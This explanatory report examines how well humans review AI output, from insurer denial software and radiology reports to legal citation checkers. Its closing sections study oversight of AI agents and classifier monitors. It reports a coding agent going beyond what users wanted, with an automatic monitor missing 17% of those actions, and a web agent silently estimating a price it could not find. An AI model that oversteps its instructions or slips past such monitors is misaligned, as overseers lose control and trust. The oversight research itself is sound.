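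*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota.

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers allege that the software's recommendations dictated coverage decisions and that naviHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who did not follow them. Potter, a critic of the industry, writes that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length, which is about five hours for an average stay of 20 days.

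UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict software decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review each patient's clinical information without relying on the software.

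Even on this account, the software could affect the number of denials. Coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to check whether a patient still needs the facility. A shorter forecast can lead to an earlier check, which gives a doctor an earlier opportunity to end coverage. Even if a doctor decided every case personally, without seeing the forecast, the software would still influence which cases arrived and when.

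The court has not decided which side is right. The judge threw out most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but kept those based on UnitedHealth's contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves open for now whether nH Predict makes those decisions. It accepts UnitedHealth's evidence that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals. It also requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on the tool's purpose, the projected savings and how the company evaluated the coordinators.

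Both the court and the patients' lawyers cite a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise doesn't show that nH Predict caused the extra denials, because naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software when it took over UnitedHealth's reviews in July 2019. The denial rate also covers care in rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where, on the court's reading of the evidence, naviHealth doesn't use the tool.

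A ruling on the main question is at least a year away. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) proposes, as one measure of damages, the extra premium that customers paid for a review by clinicians that the patients say customers did not get.

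### What successful appeals can and cannot prove

The best recent figures on denials come from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review had 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care professionals.

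The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. For every 1,000 requests, that means 120 denials, about 22 appeals and 20 or 21 reversals. The insurers upheld about one denial on appeal, and the other 98 were never appealed.

Suppose that every reversed denial was wrong and that every denial upheld on appeal was right. The share of all denials that were wrong then depends on the 82% that nobody appealed:

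| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 13% | 28% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 95%, as among those appealed | 95% |
| All | 99% |

The true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the figure below 95%. But frail hospital patients may give up even when their cases are strong.

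An earlier investigation avoided this problem by having experts review denials whether or not anyone had appealed. The experts judged 13% of Medicare Advantage's prior authorization denials to be wrong, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022). That is below the lowest figure in the table, possibly because the earlier review covered all kinds of care and errors were especially common in a few areas, including care after a hospital stay. Some reversed denials may also have been reasonable given the evidence the first reviewer had, since a doctor who appeals can send records that were missing from the first request.

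naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors 9%. By these figures, naviHealth issued nearly three-fifths of all the denials. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of its denials, slightly more than the overall rate.

The data do not show which denials any software proposed, so the 97% cannot be read as nH Predict's error rate. UnitedHealth told the court that coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before the month that HHS OIG examined. If that is correct, the tool was not used in these denials. HHS OIG's figures also concern admission to a facility, whereas most of the patients in the lawsuit say that UnitedHealth cut short a stay that had already begun.

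The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict is even weaker evidence. Potter traces it to the patients' complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. By the same calculation as before, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required it for certain procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The procedures include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulation and some surgeries. Six private companies review the requests, and Medicare invited them to use AI. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*, strongly criticises the pilot but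 also sets out the case for it, which is that traditional Medicare pays for each service and so can encourage doctors to order care that patients don't need.

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes two safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But the companies' pay still depends on requests that don't lead to a paid claim, so a denial can earn them money.

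Taking back the payment removes that incentive only if patients appeal. If they appealed 18% of wrong denials and won 95% of those appeals, as with the nursing facilities, a company would keep its payment for 83% of the wrong denials. WISeR patients may appeal more or less often, but the safeguard will be weak unless most people with a good case appeal.

Between January and March, Medicare wrote to four of the pilot's six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the pilot's records. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that about 1,000 pages of them show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, reports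 5,944 denials, disclosed through a lawsuit, and a wait of 83 days. Without the number of requests and an independent check of the decisions, a count of denials is little evidence of how well the clinicians reviewed them. The delays are easier to interpret, because requiring a person to review each denial creates a queue if there are too few people, and patients go without treatment while their requests are in the queue, whatever the eventual decision.

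Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports health officials' view that prior authorization helps reduce fraud and contain costs. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett. It found that in the first six months of the prior authorization pilot, use of steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly.

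The pilot probably caused the fall in use, since use fell only in the targeted services. The study counted procedures for all patients, not only those in Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger. But the figures don't separate correct denials from wrong ones, or from cases in which the patient was still waiting or the doctor never sent a request. Levin-Scherz notes that experts regard all the targeted procedures as low-value care but that some patients might benefit from them. If the pilot mostly stopped procedures that would have done no good, it succeeded despite the delays. To find out, Medicare would need independent doctors to examine a random sample of the denials and of the cases in which doctors withdrew a request or never made one.

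### What the law asks of the doctor who signs

Many American states required an insurer's doctor to review a claim before denying it on medical grounds. When ProPublica described PxDx to Maryland's insurance regulator, the regulator replied that a doctor who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. California's rules called for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim. Cigna used PxDx for more than a decade under laws of this kind. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that his team had worried about a "legal gray zone" and that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

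California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, is one of the newer laws that address AI by name. It allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and it requires an insurer's AI tool to consider the patient's own medical history rather than rely solely on group data. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, treats the Act as part of a wider effort to restrict AI-driven denials.

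The rule about group data is the more useful addition, because it limits what the software may recommend before a doctor sees the case. The rule about who decides might not have stopped PxDx, since a licensed doctor signed every denial. To make that rule effective, regulators would have to look at how doctors decide, for example by checking whether they opened the file. Insurers' systems can record that, although opening a file doesn't prove the doctor read it.

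State laws may also have limited reach over Medicare Advantage. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed several state-law claims because the federal Medicare Act overrode them. A patient who tried to use California's Act against a Medicare Advantage insurer could face the same objection.

### Incentives as a rival explanation

The insurance record may be better evidence of what insurers wanted than of what human reviewers can do. For PxDx, the evidence of a financial motive is strong. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna paid many small claims. The legal duty to review had therefore protected patients even if reviewers caught no errors, because it made small claims too expensive to deny. PxDx removed that protection by reducing the doctor's part to a click.

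In 2014, Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after estimating that doing so would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost $200, reviewing those denials properly would have cost about $3.6 million, so the change would save money only if the doctors did not read the files.

Catching a mistake also cost money. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If it wrongly refused to pay for a $350 test, correcting the mistake before the letter went out would cost the full $350. Leaving it in place would cost an average of $17.50, even if every appeal succeeded, plus the expense of handling a few appeals. In Lijo's search model, checking is worthwhile only when missing an error is worse for the reviewer than correcting it. Here, missing an error was far cheaper, so a reviewer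 who counted only the plan's money would not check at all, however many denials were wrong.

Cigna's doctors could also do better when they tried. Debby Day, the medical director who read patients' records before deciding, said her bosses pressed her to work faster. She did have too little time, but that was because of her employer.

The case for incentives is less clear in Medicare Advantage, but the variation between insurers is one argument for it. HHS OIG found that individual insurers denied between 0.4% and 23% of nursing-facility requests. All of them must follow the same basic Medicare coverage rules, and their doctors are presumably similarly attentive, so company policy seems a likelier cause of such a wide range than human error. Differences in their patients or in how carefully hospitals prepare requests could also explain some of it.

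Insurers also deny expensive care more often. Traditional Medicare pays an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in a rehabilitation hospital and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. A companion study by the inspector general, reported by MedCity News (2026), found that UnitedHealth denied 66% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 71% for long-term care hospitals, compared with 41% and 42% at insurers outside the three largest. According to UnitedHealth's evidence, naviHealth does not use nH Predict, the software at the centre of the lawsuit, for either type of hospital, so the highest denial rates occurred without it.

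Either a desire to save money or stricter medical criteria for more intensive care could explain this pattern. The appeal results somewhat support the second explanation. Insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for nursing facilities, but only 43% for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term care hospitals. If cost alone drove the denials, those for the most expensive care should have been wrong at least as often.

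The 95% reversal rate is by itself consistent with either account. Insurers reversed nearly every nursing-facility denial that someone challenged, so their staff could evidently recognise a valid request on a second look. The first reviewer may have been under pressure to deny, been rushed, or had an incomplete file.

Incentives therefore explain most of what happened with PxDx and an unknown part of the rest. They can't fully explain weak review in general, because the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment gained nothing by accepting wrong suggestions and accepted most of them anyway. PxDx provides almost no evidence about how many errors a doctor would catch after opening the file, because the system was built so that doctors didn't have to open it. A direct test of the effect of incentives would give two groups of doctors the same files and time, pay one group a flat fee and the other a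 share of the savings, and have independent doctors judge the results. No insurer appears to have published such a test.

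## Trials of ways to make review catch more

Dratsch's radiologists missed most of the AI's errors even with the mammogram in front of them, so making an insurer's doctors open every file would only be a start. Researchers have tested several ways to help people who do look at the evidence, and have also tested using AI systems as checkers. Most trials on people used students or members of the public, so they are better evidence of whether a remedy works than of how much it would help a hospital or law firm.

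### Warnings and training

The easiest remedy is a notice that the AI can be wrong, which takes seconds to read and is meant to make readers trust the AI less and check more. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this with 186 medical students, who diagnosed three written cases and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for a different diagnosis. Students who saw a prominent warning switched 15.9% of the time, and those who didn't switched 15.3% of the time. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Each case also fitted both diagnoses, so switching wasn't clearly a mistake, and so few students switched without the warning that it had little room to reduce switching.

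Any effect may also wear off. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a fixed reminder to verify the AI's answer, and acknowledges that the reminder might stop working once people have used the system for a long time.

More specific warnings make people check AI output more often on some tasks. Scientific American describes a study in which researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about the summaries checked them significantly more often. The warning had no significant effect on the mathematics problems, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI's mathematics, and others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that "awareness alone isn't enough". These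 results don't show whether the warnings helped students catch more errors.

People can also trust AI less in general and still believe what it tells them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in which reading about AI's limitations lowered trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. Correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence. By analogy, warning a lawyer that AI invents cases may help less than telling her which cited case doesn't exist.

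Training has a similar record. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) gave some high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students as a whole, including those who didn't get the text, adopted 52.1% of ChatGPT's wrong suggestions on mathematics puzzles. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice. The course didn't prevent this effect, and without an untrained group the trial can't show whether the course reduced it.

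### Judging first, pausing and giving reasons

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that sometimes gave them false information. Those who relied on it too much tended to skip understanding the task and to paste in whole paragraphs. This suggests that thinking first protects people from relying too much on the model, although careful people may be more likely both to think first and to check what it tells them.

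The best test on professionals, the Milan mammography experiment described earlier, found almost no benefit from having radiologists read the image before seeing the advice. Reading the image first reduced the number of altered recommendations they followed by only about four out of 180.

In a simulation of drone warfare that Scientific American describes, participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants before a robot commented. Their first answers were mostly right and the robot's comments were random, but participants reversed most of the answers it disagreed with. Kıyak's medical students also answered first but seldom switched. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the difference in results probably reflects the tasks and the people more than the order. Judging first also leaves a record, which lets a hospital see how often its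 doctors abandon a correct first opinion.

This approach requires the reviewer to make a complete judgement before seeing the AI's output. European screening programmes already include that work, because a radiologist reads every mammogram anyway. A lawyer would have to research the question before opening the AI's draft, which removes most of the reason for having one. The lawyer could instead spend five minutes beforehand listing the cases the brief ought to cite, in order to catch omissions, but none of these trials tested that.

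Requiring reviewers to pause or give reasons is an idea from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt snap decisions. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explaining the AI's recommendation did. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking, though they may have been the people who least needed help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduce overreliance most also tend to be the most frustrating, and that too much interruption can make people perform worse.

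A pause gives reviewers more time but no new evidence. One Cigna doctor denied 60,000 claims in a month. A 30-second pause on each would have added 500 hours to the work without requiring the doctor to open the files.

### Links from each claim to its source

Links to sources help reviewers find errors faster. In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find an error halves the number that reviewers miss. Unlike the other remedies, links can save reviewers time, as they may have done for the law students whose AI assistant quoted the court filings.

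People don't always draw the right conclusion from a source. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) answered questions with ChatGPT's help. They answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and had checked sources in seven of those cases. In four other cases, they checked sources and still agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answer. They therefore corrected seven of at least 11 wrong answers they checked, or at most 64%. These numbers are very small, and participants chose when to check.

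The greater weakness of links is that they lead only to sources the draft mentions, so they can't reveal a missing case.

### A second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors will together catch 91% if their misses are unrelated (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), but only 70% if they miss the same ones. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which is more realistic. Radiologists in the study proofread 100 reports containing 64 planted errors. Two fully qualified radiologists found 44 and 42 errors, and their agreement was barely better than chance (0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If their misses were unrelated, the pair would have found about 89% of the errors. The most similar pair of readers scored 0.66, and adding a second reader that similar to the first would have caught far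 fewer extra errors.

A second review can still leave errors behind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, 2026) examined 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital where junior radiologists write the reports and senior ones review them. They found at least one error in 4.6% of the reports. Some errors were slips such as a misnumbered list, and the researchers didn't grade the errors by severity.

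The main objection to adding a second reader is the time it takes. Northwestern's radiologists saved about 29 seconds per X-ray by starting from AI drafts, so a second reader who spent one minute on each would take about twice the time saved.

### Planted test items

After fifty good drafts in a row, a reviewer may stop expecting a bad one. An employer can add drafts with deliberate errors to the queue and tell reviewers afterwards which errors they missed, as long as it removes any missed error before the work takes effect.

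There appears to be no published trial of this on professionals who review AI drafts. The closest evidence is an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, half of the 450 participants earned a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted most of it. The experiment didn't test the bonus and the feedback separately. Participants also got feedback on every puzzle, whereas a reviewer would get it only on the planted errors.

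Lijo's search model gives a rough estimate of how much review time planted errors add. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a real error, the employer plants errors in another 2%, and, as before, an error takes five minutes on average to find and wastes ten hours if it escapes. A reviewer who can't tell planted errors from real ones, and takes both equally seriously, will spend 7.7 minutes checking each draft instead of 4.3. The catch rate rises from 58% to 79%, and the number of real errors that escape falls by half, from 0.85 to 0.42 per 100 drafts.

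However, the extra checking takes about 350 minutes per 100 drafts and prevents only about 250 minutes of losses. Planting errors therefore wastes time unless reviewers were checking too little, for example because they overestimated the AI or because other people bore most of the harm.

### AI proofreaders and citation checkers

AI checkers rely on flaws being easier to confirm than to discover, as do debate and similar proposals for supervising advanced AI. In the Princeton benchmark by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors with search tools (an F1 score of 55.0%) and 58.2% without them. With the tools, it caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but 52.8% of wrong page references, because the page numbers of many opinions are available only in commercial databases.

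Limited access also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, the free database, did not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of these as errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. A checker connected to Westlaw should avoid many of these mistakes. GPT-5 also reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, although a typical excerpt had only two citations. One full brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000.

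When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the model Opus 4.8, 76.1% of its flags were correct, compared with 40.8% for GPT-5, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. A lawyer should probably prefer GPT-5's result, since dismissing a false alarm usually takes minutes and a missed fabrication can lead to sanctions. Newer models have superseded both, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a checker can notice a missing case.

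Results for radiology reports vary widely. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, planted one error in each of 1,024 reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. Both did worst on physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. GPT-4.1 detected fewer than half of these. Newer models have since replaced both, and the researchers deliberately gave them basic instructions with no examples.

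Instructions can greatly affect how many errors a model finds. In Shen and colleagues' test with planted errors, DeepSeek-R1 found 60.9% when it had only a description of the task and 84.4% when it also had six example reports. Trainee radiologists in the second round found 52–53%, and senior radiologists found 84–94%. The researchers then ran DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have also superseded, on 800 real emergency reports that no senior doctor had yet reviewed. It flagged 207, of which 117 (56.5%) contained a real error. About a fifth of the 90 false alarms still suggested a useful improvement to the report.

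Wang and colleagues report much better results. Qwen3, the best of the five models they tried, flagged 99% of the reports that contained an error, and 90% of its flags were correct. On 300 faulty reports, it identified and correctly classified 96% of the errors, taking about six seconds per report. Three radiologists did so for 45–67% of the errors, taking about a minute per report. These figures may understate the radiologists' ability, because an error they noticed but put in the wrong category counted as missed.

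In all three radiology studies, the AI received only the text of the report. Such a checker can detect when the conclusion omits a fracture mentioned in the findings, but not when the radiologist overlooked the fracture on the image. Even Qwen3's 99% therefore doesn't include the errors that the radiologists in Dratsch's and Taib's studies made.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports contain an error, and a checker flags 90% of the faulty reports (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). It flags 18 faulty reports and 98 sound ones, so only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

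The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common errors are. These figures all assume 90% sensitivity:

| Reports with an error | Correct flags at 90% specificity | Correct flags at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 31% |

As the drafting AI improves and makes fewer errors, a larger share of an unchanged checker's flags will be false, and reviewers may start dismissing them without looking. In Shen and colleagues' study, 56.5% of DeepSeek-R1's flags were correct, which was possible because at least 15% of the reports contained an error. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged at least 13% of the sound reports. If only 2% of reports were faulty, a checker with the same false-alarm rate that found 90% of errors would be right in only about 12% of its flags.

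*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) used 1,000 reports from an American hospital database to test a way to reduce false alarms. OpenAI's o3, since superseded by newer models, first checked the reports in a single step. It flagged 192, of which only 12 contained an error. In the second version, a cheaper model removed irrelevant text, then o3 listed possible errors and reconsidered each one separately. This version flagged 88 reports, of which 14 contained an error.

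If a radiologist takes a minute to check each flag, they spend 16 minutes for each real error with the first version and about six with the second. Running the second version on all 1,000 reports cost $5.57, which the researchers estimate is about the cost of 70 seconds of a radiologist's time. Spending much more on computing is therefore worthwhile if it prevents even a few false alarms.

### Blind spots that two models share

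An AI checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the draft. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, half of them caused by false information that both models learned in training. If the checker finds 90% of the other errors and none of the shared ones, it catches 45 of the 100. Tests with planted errors can miss this problem, because the drafting model might never make the errors that researchers plant.

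Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared two signs that a model's answer is wrong: the uncertainty of the model that wrote it, and the improbability of its wording according to a different model. They scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the average score was 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty and 0.73 for improbability according to the second model. In one pair of similarly sized models from different developers, the scores were 0.50 and 0.90.

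On that exam, a larger difference in ability between the two models didn't make the second one better at detecting errors. The second model's advantage was smaller on mathematics, and on some trivia questions the first model's own uncertainty was a better sign of error. The models were small and are now old. The experiment also didn't test a model checking its own finished work, so it supports using a different model but doesn't show how much a hospital or law firm would gain.

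Shen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 agreed only moderately at best on where the errors were, so running both would probably catch more errors than either alone, but would also produce more false alarms. Accepting only the flags they share would reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

Search tools may be better protection than a second model. A complete legal database won't contain an invented case, whichever model searches it, and a model that opens an opinion doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

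### Better checking, or the same work moved elsewhere

The best-supported ways to help reviewers catch more errors give them evidence that would otherwise take a long time to find. Source links do this, and so do AI checkers that look up citations or compare parts of a report with each other. Feedback on planted errors may also work, by making reviewers look for longer. Little evidence supports general warnings or short courses.

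Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's output, or adding a second reviewer, mostly moves work back to people. Both may be worth the extra work where a missed error is very harmful, but they can use up all the time the AI saved. A forced pause also takes time, and whether it helps reviewers catch errors depends on what they do during it.

With an AI checker, the reviewer judges flags instead of searching for errors. In the example with 1,000 reports, she examines 116 flags rather than reading every report. At a minute per flag or report, that takes about two hours instead of almost 17. If she judges every flag correctly, she catches 90% of the errors, more than any of Wang's radiologists found by reading. For inconsistencies within a text, AI checkers therefore improve review and don't just transfer work.

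A text checker saves a reviewer no work in finding a nodule that nobody described or a precedent that nobody cited. Relying on AI may also make her worse at finding them. Digital Watch's *MIT study warns of AI reliance in news verification* describes a month-long study of 67 people who judged whether news items were true. They were 21% more accurate with an AI chatbot's help, but their accuracy on new items without the chatbot declined. The researchers told MIT News that the effect depends on whether the AI acts as a "coach" or a "crutch", so a checker that makes reviewers look for the error before revealing it might do less damage.

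## Plans for advanced AI that depend on human approval

Governments and AI companies also promise human approval for systems much more capable than the ones that draft X-ray reports and legal briefs. The plans differ in what the person has to verify and how often, from hundreds of small approvals a day to a single decision that takes months.

### What the person would approve

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands on a computer. One plan for keeping agents safe is to have a person approve each risky action. In its original default mode, the coding agent Claude Code needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day this way. To decide on a request properly, the user has to work out what the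 command would do and whether it fits the task.

Other plans require human approval only for a few large decisions, such as releasing a model or using it to build the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Governments could also block risky training.

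In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. This could mean that a person must approve every action or only the major decisions. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement could likewise mean a handful of approvals or thousands, depending on whether a person approves a whole operation or each target within it.

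AI developers also plan to have people judge AI work with help from other AI, mostly to produce ratings for training new models. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), suggests showing human raters AI-written criticisms of the answer they are rating. It also warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Raters' mistakes can spread, because a model trained on their ratings learns to produce whatever they tend to approve.

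### Checking what an agent did

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and writes code. The agent logs its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Working with the agent, they got the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the right answer.

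The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

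In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with the ordinary log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. Overall, they judged 73% of the answers correctly with the log and 77% with the new interface.

Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The small gain came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the log. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error with the new interface, they were more confident that the agent was right (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The study included too few wrong answers to rule out a moderate effect on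 the catch rate in either direction.

### Approval fatigue

Participants in Microsoft's last two studies only had to decide whether an answer was right, but people using a coding agent have to deal with permission requests while doing other work. Anthropic studied this situation by paying 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

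The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, the testers who answered that many requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Testers might have been more careful if the code had been their own. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious. Other dangerous commands could be harder to notice.

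In real use, people accept nearly every permission request. Anthropic put the figure at 93% in its earlier article and at 97% in August 2026. Most of the commands were probably safe, so neither figure measures how often people catch dangerous ones, and the rise could just as easily be due to better models as to wearier users. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but they may have been rejecting plans they disliked rather than dangerous ones. In a quarter of interactive sessions, people avoid the requests by starting with permission checks turned off.

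Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from people. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the March launch of "auto mode", in which AI classifiers decide whether an action may go ahead. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and teams. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

The testers would have added very little to auto mode's protection. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands auto mode missed were therefore probably harder for people to catch too.

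These figures come from Anthropic and support its own product, which is more attractive if it interrupts users less. In an earlier test with less favorable results, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

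### Debate between AI systems

Scalable oversight is meant to make the person's task easier, not to remove it. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Developers could train the systems to win. If a lie is harder to defend than to expose, honest argument should be the best strategy, and the judge can concentrate on the disputed points without redoing all the work.

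Experiments on debate usually compare it with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as someone with such an adviser. A doctor signing an AI draft is in that position too, although the draft is usually right and no one has told the AI to defend a false answer.

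In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser. It had reference sources that the judges lacked, but the judges could ask it questions.

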